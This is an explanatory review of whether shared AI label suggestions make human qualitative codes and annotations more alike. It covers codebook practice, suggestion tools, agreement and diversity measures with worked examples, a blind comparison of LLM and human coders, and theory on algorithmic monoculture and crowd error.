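# Does AI assistance make human codes and labels more alike? Shared suggestions, agreement and lost variety in qualitative coding and annotation

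## What coding, annotation and suggestion models are

In qualitative coding, a researcher analyses interviews, field notes and other text by attaching a short label, called a code, to each passage that bears on the research question. Annotation is a similar practice in computer science, in which people assign labels from a ready-made list to items of data, often so that a model can learn from them. Both usually involve several people, and AI systems now suggest labels to them as they read.

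Suppose two people label the same interview with a system that suggests labels to both. Each accepts some of the suggestions, and their final labels match unusually well. The suggestions may have helped both understand the text better by pointing out something they would otherwise have missed. Or both may have copied from the same source, in which case their agreement reflects the source much more than the interview. *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus* (2026) describes the extreme case, where the coders are two copies of one AI model. High agreement between them proves little, because they could be "consistently wrong in the same way". People who take suggestions from a common source face a milder version of this problem, and experiments are needed to measure how much milder.

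### From transcript to codebook

Most team coding follows some version of a six-step procedure by Richards and Hemphill. Gao, Choo and colleagues (2023), in *CoAIcoder*, built a coding tool and tested it on mock job interviews, one of which can illustrate the steps. In it, a biology student hopes for a future in medicine but cannot choose between medical school and research, and adds, "I'm not sure specifically what path yet".

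After a planning meeting, the coders begin with open coding. No list of codes exists yet, so each coder invents labels from the data. One might label the student's answer "uncertain about the future" and another "interest in medicine", and both labels would fit what the student said. The coders work alone at this stage because someone who has seen a colleague's label may just adopt it.

Then they meet, compare labels passage by passage, and discuss their disagreements. From this they write a codebook, the agreed list of codes with their definitions, usually with sample quotations and rules for what each code includes and excludes. One pair in the study by Gao and colleagues spent 27 minutes building theirs. They placed the student's answer under "uncertain about the future", within a broader group called "interest and goals". In a full-scale project, the coders would next test the draft codebook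 on two or three transcripts, revise it, and repeat until the codes stop changing. They would then apply it to all the data, including the transcripts they coded at the start, and hold a last meeting to settle the themes.

This process is slow, and the discussion takes longer than the coding. A doctoral student told Gao and colleagues that a 30-minute interview runs to seven or eight thousand words, which take an hour or two to code alone and another three hours to discuss. A tool that helps coders agree sooner therefore shortens the slowest part of the process. Teams in a hurry can also divide the transcripts among themselves, which Richards and Hemphill call split coding. This is faster but less rigorous, because only one person reads each passage.

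### Annotation with a fixed list

An annotator starts where the qualitative coder finishes, with the list already written. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Noise to Nuance*, set 101 papers on the annotation of subjective text against the methods literature on qualitative analysis. The main contrasts they found are these:

| | Annotation | Qualitative coding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who writes the labels | Researchers, who may never apply them | The coders themselves |
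| Changes to the labels | Rare once work has begun | Frequent, as understanding grows |
| Unit of text | Fixed in advance | The coder's choice |
| When the work stops | The dataset reaches its planned size | New data bring no new codes |
| Product | Texts with labels attached | Insights and theory |
| Usual test of quality | Agreement between annotators; performance of a model trained on the labels | Rigour of the process; depth and relevance of the findings |

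Applying a settled codebook in qualitative research is much like annotation, but open coding differs in what an AI suggestion can change. If a coder accepts a suggestion during open coding, it may replace a code that nobody will now invent. In annotation, the list of labels is fixed, so a suggestion can't remove a label from it. Suggestions can still change the label distribution, which is the share of all assigned labels that goes to each one, and a category that stays on the list may almost disappear from the data.

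### Why teams use several coders

Using several coders on large bodies of text can reduce error and increase trust in the results, according to *Ease on Down the Code* (Ganji, Orand and McDonald, 2018). The paper also cites the methodologist Rosaline Barbour, who most values a second coder for offering rival interpretations, as a "devil's advocate" who makes the team consider another explanation. A team may also find more in the data than one coder would. Open coding has no answer key, so *A Computational Method for Measuring “Open Codes” in Qualitative Analysis* (2024) compares each coder with the combined codes of a whole team, which may come closer to what the data could yield.

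These purposes conflict, because a team checking for mistakes wants its coders to agree, but a team looking for rival interpretations gains nothing from a second coder who always agrees with the first. *Collaborative coding in inductive content analysis* shows that the methods literature has never settled which purpose comes first. Some textbooks require a second coder as a check on reliability, and others question whether agreement validates an interpretation at all.

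Two ordinary projects show the two attitudes to disagreement. In *Nomothetic and idiographic determinants of dietary lapses and adherence*, two student assistants sorted 5,697 pieces of text into categories from a coding manual. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give, was 0.88. They discussed the 721 pieces on which they differed until each had one unambiguous category, and the first author approved the outcome. Disagreement in that study was error, and it was right to remove it. *Beyond Blueprints*, a study of how engineers design flood defences, had an engineer and a social scientist code the same material, and their kappa was only 0.55. The engineer had marked passages as being about uncertainty that the social scientist had not. The researchers worked through these differences too, but also took them as a sign of what coders from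 different disciplines bring.

Annotation has moved some way from treating disagreement as noise towards treating it as information. The older practice was to collect several labels per item, keep the majority's choice and discard the rest. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, separate annotation error, such as a misread instruction or a misclick, from "human label variation", the legitimate disagreement that comes from ambiguous items and differing perspectives. Better training and clearer guidelines reduce the errors but cannot remove the variation, and Xu and colleagues argue that they should not. They report that in two datasets of human preferences between AI answers, more than 30% of examples contain disagreement, and pure error explains fewer than a quarter of those cases. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites evidence that disagreement over whether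 one sentence follows from another persists as researchers collect more ratings.

A finer breakdown comes from *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), which offers a statistical model of how a label comes about. The label that a person gives to an item depends on

- the meaning that the item has for people in general,
- that person's own departure from the general meaning,
- how hard the item is for anyone,
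- the person's stable habits across items,
- passing noise, such as a moment's inattention.

An AI suggestion could make two annotators agree more often by correcting careless mistakes, which few people would object to. It could also do so by replacing each annotator's own reading of the item. Kappa would rise in both cases, so a higher kappa doesn't show which one happened.

In *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research*, McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte (2019) advise measuring agreement when several people apply an existing codebook or when the researchers mean to report counts. They see little sense in measuring it when developing the codes is itself part of the analysis, where pursuing agreement can do harm by pushing minority perspectives out of the findings. In their sample of papers from two conferences on human-computer interaction, only about one qualitative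 paper in nine reported a statistical measure of this kind. They also distinguish agreement that coders reach by talking from reliability, where coders independently apply the same code. AI suggestions blur that distinction, because two coders who never discuss their work can still not be independent if they both use the same AI.

Teams that code without AI are an imperfect baseline. Halpin (2025), in *Navigating Consensus in Team-Based Qualitative Research*, argues that power imbalances, pressure to align and bargaining shape what a group of coders agrees on, and that forced consensus makes the results less trustworthy. The fair comparison for an AI-assisted team is therefore a real team that includes a senior member. Evidence that AI narrows the range of codes would not by itself show that it does so more than a confident senior researcher does.

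### One idea in two wordings, or two ideas

Whether a lost disagreement matters depends on what kind of disagreement it was. Gao and colleagues use a distinction from *Conceptualizing Disagreement in Qualitative Coding* (Zade, Drouhard and colleagues, 2018) between *diversity*, where two coders express the same interpretation differently, and *divergence*, where their interpretations are distinct or even opposed. If one coder labels the biology student's answer "uncertain about the future" and the other writes "not sure about career goal", that is diversity, and a tool that leads both to the same phrase only makes the wording consistent. If the other coder writes "interest in medicine", the two have noticed different things, and the team loses an observation when the tool leads them to the same phrase.

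The word "diversity" is awkward here because *code diversity* elsewhere means the number of distinct codes that a team produces after merging synonyms. That merging removes the kind of diversity that Zade and colleagues describe.

Agreement scores do not separate real conflicts from cases where coders use different names for the same thing. In *LLM-in-the-loop* (2023), one respondent kept things "in a notes tab on my phone". A coder could reasonably choose "Digital Notes" or "Notes", which belong to the same theme, but if two coders choose differently, measured agreement falls just as it would in a real conflict. Such cases made up 5 of the 22 mismatches in one of the study's datasets. Human teams sort them out by discussing what the codes mean. In *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), two researchers reviewed their log of disputed items every week and asked whether the two codes for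 each item named different things or described the same thing differently.

It is not always obvious whether two codes express the same idea. One of the researchers whom Gao and colleagues interviewed recalled a user's complaint that a chatbot "did not understand me". One coder wrote "chatbot is stupid", and the other wrote "chatbot has insufficient data". The second code gives a cause that someone could fix, while the first is only a criticism, so a designer reading the codebook would respond to each differently. Yet Gao and colleagues bring up the case while discussing diversity, as if the two codes were variants of one idea. Any count of distinct codes depends on many decisions like this one.

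### Where the suggestions come from

A suggestion model is any AI system that proposes codes or labels to a person, who can accept or reject them. Some coding tools use a model differently. In *Aeonium* (Drouhard, Chen and colleagues, 2017), the model highlights ambiguous and inconsistent coding so that the team can review it. For the question of copying, the most important feature of a suggestion is whose judgement it reflects, and there are three main possibilities.

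Some models learn from **the coder's own earlier codes** and make suggestions only to that coder. When a new passage resembles one the coder has already labelled, the model suggests the same label. Six of the eight researchers whom Gao and colleagues interviewed wanted AI suggestions, and their own coding history was the favourite source. One of them still wanted no suggestions until the first round of coding was over, because "any suggestion is biased". This type of model can make a coder more repetitive, but it cannot carry ideas from one coder to another.

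**Some models suggest a colleague's codes, or the team's.** One model learns from several coders and makes suggestions to all of them. In the tool that Gao and colleagues built, a coder selects a passage and can ask for suggestions. The model then lists up to five codes, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. It retrains on the latest codes in the background, in a cycle of about 10 to 20 seconds. The model is a classifier, which sorts new text into categories it has already seen, so it suggests only codes that someone on the team wrote. If the coders work in turn, the second coder starts with suggestions that come entirely from the first coder's codes.

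Six of the eight interviewees had complained that in shared documents they could see each other's codes and felt influenced by them. Gao and colleagues offered the model as a remedy, an intermediary that would make coders aware of their differences without showing them each other's work directly. But the suggestions still pass one coder's codes to the other, without a name attached. The participants believed that the AI had generated the codes until the researchers explained in the final interview that the suggestions drew on a partner's codes. Whether people rely more on an anonymous machine or on a named colleague is an open question, which this design does not address.

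**A general large language model**, such as those behind ChatGPT, can propose a code for a passage without any training on the project. The commercial program Atlas.ti Web added OpenAI's GPT model in March 2023, at first to code whole documents at one click and later to make suggestions on request. *CollabCoder* (2024) describes a research tool with a drop-down list that shows new codes from GPT alongside the three most relevant past codes from the coder's personal codebook. The list takes about five seconds to appear, which gives the coder a moment to think first.

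Unlike the classifier, a language model can propose a code that nobody on the team has thought of, so it could in principle widen the team's range of codes. But all the coders get suggestions from the same model. *CollabCoder* keeps coders' workspaces separate during open coding so that they don't influence each other, but GPT can still influence them both. In the paper's worked example, Alice labels a review of a business book "Excellent guide for new college students" and Bob writes "Excellent read for aspiring business students". They can't agree on a wording, so they ask GPT and adopt its suggestion, "Essential college guide for business students". GPT could therefore have influenced both original codes as well as the final one.

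### The range of one coder and the range of a group

Suppose that two coders, working without AI, each produce six codes for an interview, with two in common. The team then has ten distinct codes. If both coders instead use the same suggestion model and produce the same eight codes, each has a third more codes than before, but the team has only eight distinct codes, a fifth fewer.

Individual diversity is the variety within one person's work, and collective diversity is how much different people's work differs. A fall in collective diversity is called homogenisation. One kind of diversity can rise while the other falls, so a study that scores each coder's output separately may find an improvement and miss the homogenisation. The coders are no better placed to notice it, since each sees a longer list of codes than before. *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*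 (2025) classes the loss of differing perspectives as a procedural risk, to be addressed by changing how people work at every stage.

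## How the variety of codes and labels is measured

A study of AI suggestions needs at least two numbers, one for how often coders agree and one for how varied their codes are, because either can change without the other. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, follow an older scheme by Stirling and split variety into the number of categories, how evenly the items are spread across them, and how different the categories are from one another. A team may have thirty codes but use two of them for nearly everything, or it may use all thirty evenly even though most mean roughly the same thing. Most measures capture only one of these parts.

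### Ten excerpts and two coders

Suppose two coders each assign one code to every excerpt in a set of ten, first on their own and then with suggestions from the same model.

| Excerpt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unassisted, coder 1 | A | A | A | B | B | B | C | C | D | D |
| Unassisted, coder 2 | A | A | B | B | B | C | C | D | D | A |
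| With suggestions, coder 1 | A | A | A | A | A | B | B | B | B | B |
| With suggestions, coder 2 | A | A | A | A | B | B | B | B | B | B |

The coders match on six excerpts without suggestions and on nine with them. Some of those matches would occur even if both had assigned their labels at random, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of excerpts on which the coders match, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would match by chance. Multiplying the two coders' shares for each code and adding the results gives $p_e$. Without suggestions, each coder uses A and B three times each and C and D twice each, so $p_e$ is 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.26, and kappa is (0.60 − 0.26) / 0.74 = 0.46. With suggestions, $p_e$ is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.80.

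Kappa's correction for chance gives some protection against mistaking a narrower range of codes for better agreement. When coders use only two codes, chance matches are common, and kappa discounts them. If the assisted coders had differed on three excerpts instead of one, their raw agreement would still have risen, from 0.6 to 0.7, but kappa would have fallen to 0.40. Kappa rises only if actual disagreement shrinks by a larger proportion than chance disagreement does. In the example, actual disagreement fell by three quarters and chance disagreement by about a third, so kappa rose although half the codes were no longer used.

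Kappa in this form assumes two coders and one code per excerpt. Krippendorff's alpha, which is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, works with any number of coders and with missing labels, as *Text Annotation via Inductive Coding* (2025) explains. When a coder may attach several codes to one passage, researchers often use Jaccard overlap, the number of codes that two sets share divided by the number of different codes in both together:

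$$J(X,Y) = \frac{|X \cap Y|}{|X \cup Y|}$$

*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) gives a simple case in which one analyst assigns codes A, B and C to a line of an interview and the other assigns B and D. They share one of the four codes, so the Jaccard overlap is 0.25. The study measures agreement as the average overlap across all lines. When each analyst assigns only one code per excerpt, as in the earlier example, the overlap is always 1 or 0 and its average equals the raw agreement, 0.6 and 0.9. Jaccard overlap does not correct for chance agreement.

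### Counting codes, and who merges them

The simplest measure of variety is code diversity, the number of distinct codes after merging synonyms. It falls from four to two in the example. A related measure is code coverage, the share of a larger reference codebook that a team found:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|\text{team's codes} \cap \text{reference codes}|}{|\text{reference codes}|}$$

If the four original codes serve as the reference, coverage falls from 100% to 50%.

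With real codes, both numbers depend on someone deciding which labels mean the same thing. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, two of the researchers merged codes by hand. They put "Introduction of leadership experience", "Description of leadership experience" and "Application of leadership" under a single first-level code, "Leadership", and kept the three originals as second-level codes. An extract from one pair's codebook has five first-level codes and ten second-level codes, so the same work can count as five codes or ten. The reference codebook for coverage consolidated the common codes of all 32 pairs in the study. A code that only one pair thought of may therefore add nothing to coverage, which is a weakness in a measure of variety.

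When coders invent their own codes, kappa also depends on how codes are merged, because two people rarely write exactly the same words. Gao and colleagues calculated kappa only for first-level codes, because the second-level codes varied too much. They also numbered every uncoded sentence 0, so a sentence that both coders skipped counted as a match.

Software can merge codes more consistently, but it still needs a rule for how similar codes must be to merge. John Chen and colleagues tested several rules in *A Computational Method for Measuring “Open Codes” in Qualitative Analysis*, using the codes that four people and four versions of an AI coder had given to 127 online messages. Merging only identical labels left 1,509 codes. In the full procedure, an LLM writes a definition for each code, and the software repeatedly merges codes with similar labels and definitions until nothing more merges.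 This left about 860 codes, so the choice of rule alone reduced the count by more than 40%.

A merging rule can lower the count when someone contributes a new code. In an example from Chen and colleagues, "soliciting feedback" and "integrating feedback" differ enough in meaning to stay separate. If another coder adds "user feedback", which is close to both, a simple algorithm merges all three into one. Their software reduces this problem by making it harder for a code that has grown unusually large to absorb others.

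The ranking of coders was steadier than the counts, and the five highest-ranked coders kept their places under every rule that Chen and colleagues tried. A comparison between assisted and unassisted teams can therefore be useful even if the rule is imperfect, provided that the same rule applies to both and that anyone merging codes by hand does not know which team is which. However, a rule that merges too little will still overstate how much variety the AI removed, because people working separately phrase the same idea in several ways, while people who accept the same suggestion use the same words.

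### How evenly the labels fall

A count gives a code that appears once the same weight as a code that appears five hundred times, and in annotation, with its fixed list, the count may not change at all. Two measures of the label distribution address this. Both start from $p_c$, the share of all assigned labels that goes to code $c$. The Gini-Simpson index is the probability that two labels drawn at random from the pool will differ:

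$$GS = 1 - \sum_c p_c^2$$

Shannon entropy, measured in bits, is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed on average to identify a label drawn from the pool:

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

The unassisted coders' twenty labels consist of six As, six Bs, four Cs and four Ds, which gives a Gini-Simpson index of 0.74 and an entropy of 1.97 bits. Four equally common codes would give 2 bits. With suggestions, the labels consist of nine As and eleven Bs, which gives an index of 0.495 and an entropy of 0.99 bits.

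Entropy in bits is hard to picture. *Who Writes the Codebook?* (Tamme, Hantel and Schepers, 2026) converts it into an effective number of codes, $2^H$, which is the number of equally common codes that would produce the same entropy. In the example, this number falls from 3.9 to 2.0. The paper also reports normalised entropy, which is $H$ divided by its highest possible value for the number of codes in use.

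| Measure | Unassisted | With suggestions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw agreement | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| Distinct codes | 4 | 2 |
| Gini-Simpson index | 0.74 | 0.495 |
| Shannon entropy | 1.97 bits | 0.99 bits |
| Effective number of codes | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.985 | 0.993 |

Agreement rose, and variety fell on every measure except normalised entropy, which rose slightly because the labels were spread a little more evenly across the two remaining codes than across the original four. A paper that reported only normalised entropy would therefore find no loss of variety.

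Comparisons of entropy also need a common codebook. When Tamme and colleagues had eight LLMs code 668 workplace interviews on six topics, the effective number of codes ranged from 15.4 to 22.6 and closely followed the size of the codebook for each topic. The topic with the highest normalised entropy also had the lowest agreement between models. This can happen because pooled labels from several coders reflect both the variety of the material and the coders' disagreements about it.

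Because of this mixing, copying can leave the measures of variety unchanged. Suppose the suggestion model had led coder 2 to adopt all ten of coder 1's original labels. Kappa would be 1, and coder 2's four differences from coder 1 would have disappeared, but the count, the Gini-Simpson index and the entropy would be the same as without AI. To tell whether coder 2 copied labels or corrected four mistakes, a researcher needs evidence beyond the final labels, such as the labels coder 2 chose before seeing any suggestion.

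### Distance in meaning

None of these measures takes account of how different two codes are, so a mere rewording counts as much as a new observation unless someone merges it. Researchers often use embeddings to fill this gap. An embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred, that a language model computes for a piece of text, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. Each list can be treated as a direction in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles, so one minus the cosine serves as a distance. For $n$ texts with embeddings $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the mean pairwise distance is

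$$\bar{d} = 1 - \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(x_i, x_j)$$

*Automated Thematic Analysis for Clinical Qualitative Data* (2026) uses this formula to score how little the codes in a codebook repeat one another. A measure of homogenisation should instead pair codes from different coders, because pairs from one coder's list measure the range of that coder's codes.

*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2026) defines collective diversity as the average of one minus the similarity between two randomly chosen pieces of work. This equals the Gini-Simpson index if similarity is 1 for identical items and 0 for all others. If similarity is calculated from embeddings, near-synonyms count as nearly the same without anyone having to merge them by hand.

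Embeddings are convenient, but they respond to things other than meaning, including text length. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut each of 20,000 Reddit comments of at least 150 words to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words, so the writers and topics were the same at every length. With an embedding model called DeBERTa, the average similarity between comments rose from 0.904 at ten words to 0.968 at 150. With a second model, BGE, it rose from 0.452 to 0.612. With a third, mpnet, it stayed nearly flat, between 0.125 and 0.151. BGE and mpnet were both designed for comparing sentences, so choosing a model of that type is not enough to avoid the effect of length.

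Liu had earlier reported that comments by conservatives on one forum became more alike after December 2022, soon after ChatGPT's release, while comments by liberals on another changed far less. The rise in similarity was 0.0081, an eighth of what cutting the comments to different lengths could produce. Liu and Shu then replaced each comment with a random one of similar length, which removed any connection with politics or date. This placebo data still reproduced 81% of the difference between the two groups. When they compared only comments of similar length, they found no statistically significant difference between the groups.

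Codes vary in length too. GPT's "Essential college guide for business students", from the CollabCoder example, has six words where a hurried coder might write two. A tool that lengthens everyone's codes could change the average distance without changing anyone's ideas. The size of this effect for such short texts is an open question, but the placebo test is easy to run and would measure it in any given study.

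Average distance can also overstate variety. Two tight clusters of texts that point in opposite directions have about the same mean distance as texts scattered evenly in all directions, so a group with two ideas could score as high as a group with fifty. Su and colleagues compared 21 embedding-based measures on sets of 10,000 items, varying only the number of categories, only the evenness or only the difference between categories, and checked whether each measure moved in the right direction. Mean pairwise distance, the most widely used measure, did worse than several alternatives on all three parts of diversity. Graph entropy, which links the texts into a network and measures its structure, did best overall.

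Measuring variety in wording, as opposed to meaning, does not require embeddings. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) finds that the amount a file-compression program can shrink a set of texts gives much the same information as counts of repeated phrases, which are slower to compute.

### Measures built for open codes

Studies that test AI coders usually score them against a human codebook. *Agent-as-Peer-Debriefer* (2026) uses recall, the share of the human codes that the AI also found, and match rate, the share of the AI's codes that correspond to some human code. *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026), a study of interviews with survivors of firearm violence, uses nearly the same two measures but calls them "percent captured" and "percent relevant". Both papers warn that an AI code with no human counterpart may be a valid reading that the human coders missed,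 so a low match rate does not necessarily mean that the AI strayed from the text.

Chen and colleagues avoid this by using the team's combined codes as the reference, against which they calculate four scores for each coder, human or machine:

- *Coverage* is the share of the combined codes that the coder found, where a code counts for more if more coders found it. A coder who missed a code but found closely related ones gets part of the credit.
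- *Overlap* is the same calculation against the other coders only, with the coder's own contribution taken out.
- *Novelty* is the coder's share of the codes that only one person found.
- *Divergence* is the distance between the coder's distribution of codes and that of the others, on a scale that starts at 0 for identical distributions.

To test the scores, they built faults into an AI coder. They told one version to produce as many codes as it could. Its coverage and novelty rose, though novelty showed diminishing returns, and its divergence barely changed, at 67.3% against 64.9% for the normal version. Another version coded an unrelated conversation, and its coverage fell to 35.6% while its divergence rose to 75.7%. A version with both faults produced 1,775 codes, compared with 514 from the normal one, so a simple count would rank it as by far the most diverse. Its divergence of 76.3%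 was a sign of the problem, but a coder from another discipline who noticed what the rest had overlooked could also have a high divergence, so someone still has to read the codes to tell the two apart.

Divergence can also fail to reflect disagreement about individual excerpts, because it compares only how often coders used each code. In the ten-excerpt example, the unassisted coders disagreed about four excerpts but used each code as often as each other, so the distance between their distributions is exactly 0. With suggestions, they disagreed about only one excerpt, but the distance is about 0.09.

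A more serious problem arises when every member of a team uses the same AI. Chen and colleagues point out that if the whole team overlooks a theme, the combined codes lack it too, and the scores won't show the gap. The scores may even improve. In the earlier example, two coders went from six codes each to eight identical ones. Each coder's unweighted coverage of the team's codes rose from 60% to 100%, although the team lost two codes. Coverage can detect homogenisation only if the reference codes come from outside the team, ideally from people who worked without the AI.

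Studies define coverage differently. Gao and colleagues define it as the share of a merged codebook, Chen and colleagues as a weighted share of the team's codes, and Tamme and colleagues as the proportion of text passages that received any code. A single broad code such as "experience" could score close to 100% on Tamme and colleagues' measure.

### A blind test of agreement

Testing whether more agreement means better coding requires a judge who does not know where the codes came from. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, using 2,560 messages that schoolteachers had exchanged with an AI teaching assistant. The codebook had 72 items, such as "Grading" and "Unit Planning", and a message could receive several codes or none. Three trained people and five LLMs (Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-4o and GPT-5.5) coded the messages.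 The human coders worked without AI suggestions, so the study tests agreement as a measure of coding quality and does not show how suggestions affect human coders.

Liu and colleagues used Jaccard overlap, which ignores codes that neither coder applied. A message received about two of the 72 available codes on average, so any two coders agree that roughly 97% of the codes do not apply, and counting this agreement would make everyone look reliable. The average overlap was 0.30 between a human and an LLM and 0.52 between two humans. These figures come from different samples, since only 284 messages had codes from more than one person, but the gap is wide, and by the usual standard the LLMs did worse. The LLMs agreed much more with one another than with humans, with overlaps between 0.37 and 0.68 depending on the pair.

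A verifier who had taken no part in the coding then compared 855 pairs of code sets without knowing their sources. The verifier had a doctorate in education and had taught in schools. For each pair, the verifier could prefer either set, accept both or reject both. In 555 of the pairs, one set came from a human and the other from an LLM. The rest mostly compared LLMs with each other or humans with each other. The verifier expressed a preference in 515 of the human-LLM pairs, choosing the human's codes in 265 (51.5%) and the LLM's in 250 (48.5%), a difference well within what chance would produce.

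The even split is an average over models that performed very differently. Claude Opus won 58.8% of its contests with human coders and Gemini Flash 57.8%, but GPT-4o won only 39.8% and Claude Haiku 37.3%. A different set of five models could have shifted the total in either direction. When Liu and colleagues ranked all eight coders by their wins and losses, Claude Opus and the best human were statistically tied for first.

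The results for single codes are more relevant to the question of shared sources. Two human coders agreed fairly well on when to apply "ELA Skills Development", which covers reading and writing skills, with an overlap of 0.48. Yet when humans and LLMs disagreed about whether this code applied, the verifier endorsed 61% of the LLMs' uses and 30% of the humans'. Liu and colleagues conclude that the human coders shared a habit of applying some codes too narrowly. The coders had trained together for three rounds and written a common protocol, and these shared sources meant their agreement was not fully independent. The verifier favoured the humans on "Tiered Scaffolding", which means adapting support to students' different levels, endorsing 86% of their disputed uses and 27% of the LLMs'. Half of the codes had 18 or fewer disputed cases, so these percentages are rough.

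These results depend on one verifier. The 95% confidence interval for the human coders' share of wins, from 47% to 56%, accounts for chance in which messages were sampled but not for the choice of verifier. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a different expert might have sided with the human coders. If the verifier tends to apply codes generously, what looks like narrow coding by the humans may be an ordinary difference of interpretation, which a second verifier would have helped to expose.

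## Theory: why a shared source of suggestions narrows a group's range

Coders who train together can pick up the same habits, and so can coders who share an AI. Four mechanisms can cause this. The AI gives everyone the same information, so they miss the same things. Its suggestions anchor their answers. Accepting a suggestion takes less effort than inventing a code. And if the AI has learned from one coder's work, it offers that coder's vocabulary to the others. These mechanisms usually operate together, but a remedy for one may leave the others in place, so they need separate treatment.

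### A common signal

Suppose a careful coder has a 50% chance of noticing a theme in an interview. Two coders who work independently both miss it 25% of the time, so the team finds it 75% of the time. If both coders instead rely completely on a suggestion model that picks up such themes 70% of the time, each coder finds the theme more often (70% against 50%), but the team finds it less often (70% against 75%), because both coders miss whatever the model misses. With five coders, relying on the model lowers the team's chance of finding the theme from 97% to 70%.

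These invented numbers depend heavily on the assumption that the coders rely completely on the model. If both coders read as carefully as before and use the model only as an addition, the team misses the theme only when all three miss it, and its chance of finding the theme rises to 92.5%. A shared source therefore makes coders more alike either way, but it narrows the team's range only if suggestions replace the coders' own reading. The main reasons to expect this are anchoring and saved effort.

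Economists and computer scientists have studied a similar problem called *algorithmic monoculture*, in which many decision-makers rely on one algorithm. The name comes from farming, where a disease can wipe out a region that grows a single crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that monoculture can do harm even without such a shock. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one candidate from the same pool. Each firm can use its own human evaluator or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available in the ranking it uses.

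If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that hires second may have to take the algorithm's second choice. An independent ranking might have put someone else first, and under Kleinberg and Raghavan's conditions, that person is better on average than a second choice from an equally accurate list. They prove that for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm will prefer whatever the other does, although both would hire better candidates on average if both used their human evaluators. This problem disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough, since a nearly perfect ranking gives the two firms the two best candidates.

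Unlike firms, two coders can use the same code, but the value of what the second adds also depends on what the first has already supplied.

Later work presents monoculture as less of a concern. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove that when every firm chooses its source of advice selfishly, the total value of the hires is still at least half the best achievable. This holds for any number of firms, provided that each source is more likely to rank two candidates correctly than wrongly. They find the result reassuring, but a worst-case loss of up to half the value is still large.

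In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reject the popular objection that a shared algorithm shuts more people out of work, because the number of jobs is the same either way. They accept that a single algorithm wastes information if it is only about as good as each of the algorithms it replaces. Combining those algorithms into an "ensemble" would solve that problem in principle, though Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether this is feasible. For open coding, an ensemble would be a weaker remedy if it merged its members' proposals into one label, because the team would still see only one reading of each passage.

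### When a team averages its answers

Some annotation tasks ask for a number, such as a rating of how toxic a comment is, and for these the effect of convergence has an exact form. Page (2007), in *Making the Difference*, calls it the diversity prediction theorem. If $s_1, \dots, s_n$ are the guesses, $c$ is their average and $\theta$ is the truth, then

$$(c-\theta)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s_i-\theta)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s_i-c)^2$$

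The group's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their guesses. This follows from splitting each person's error into the difference between their guess and the group's average, $s_i - c$, and the difference between that average and the true value, $c - \theta$, then squaring and averaging. The cross term vanishes because deviations from an average sum to zero.

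Suppose two people estimate a quantity whose true value is 10. If they guess 6 and 14, each has a squared error of 16, but the variance of their guesses is also 16, so their average is exactly right. If both guess 12 instead, each person's squared error falls to 4, but the variance falls to 0, so the squared error of their average rises from 0 to 4.

Page illustrates the theorem with seven experts who predicted the order of the first dozen picks in the 2005 draft of American football players. Their average squared error was 137.3 and the variance of their predictions was 102.9. The group's squared error was the difference, 34.4. The best expert had a squared error of 75. If the other six had copied that expert, the average member's error would have fallen by almost half, but the group's error would have more than doubled to 75.

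When everyone copies the AI's suggestion, the group's error equals the suggestion's error. Copying therefore helps the group only if the AI is more accurate than the group's pooled answer would have been. A study that compares the AI with individual annotators uses too low a standard.

Page concludes that diversity matters as much as individual ability. That is true of the equation, but a team can't usually change one of the two terms on the right without changing the other, because both depend on the same guesses. More varied guesses can therefore make a group less accurate. Guesses of 6 and 30 have a variance of 144, far more than guesses of 6 and 14, but their average squared error is 208, so the group's squared error is 64.

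The theorem describes a set of guesses that people have already made. For the error to expect beforehand, Page uses a related formula in a set of lecture slides:

$$\mathrm{E}\left[(c-\theta)^2\right] = B^2 + \frac{1}{n}\mathrm{Var} + \frac{n-1}{n}\mathrm{Cov}$$

Here $B$ is the average bias, $\mathrm{Var}$ is the average variance of one person's answers, and $\mathrm{Cov}$ is the average covariance between two people's answers, which measures how much their errors vary together. Suppose the variance is 4. With twenty independent annotators, the last two terms add up to 0.2. If a common suggestion raises the covariance to 3, the sum rises to 3.05, and adding more annotators cannot bring it below 3.

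Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) showed that the simple average of a group's judgements does not always beat the judgement of one member if that member is chosen in a way that favours skill, rather than at random. They also showed that some rule for combining the judgements always does.

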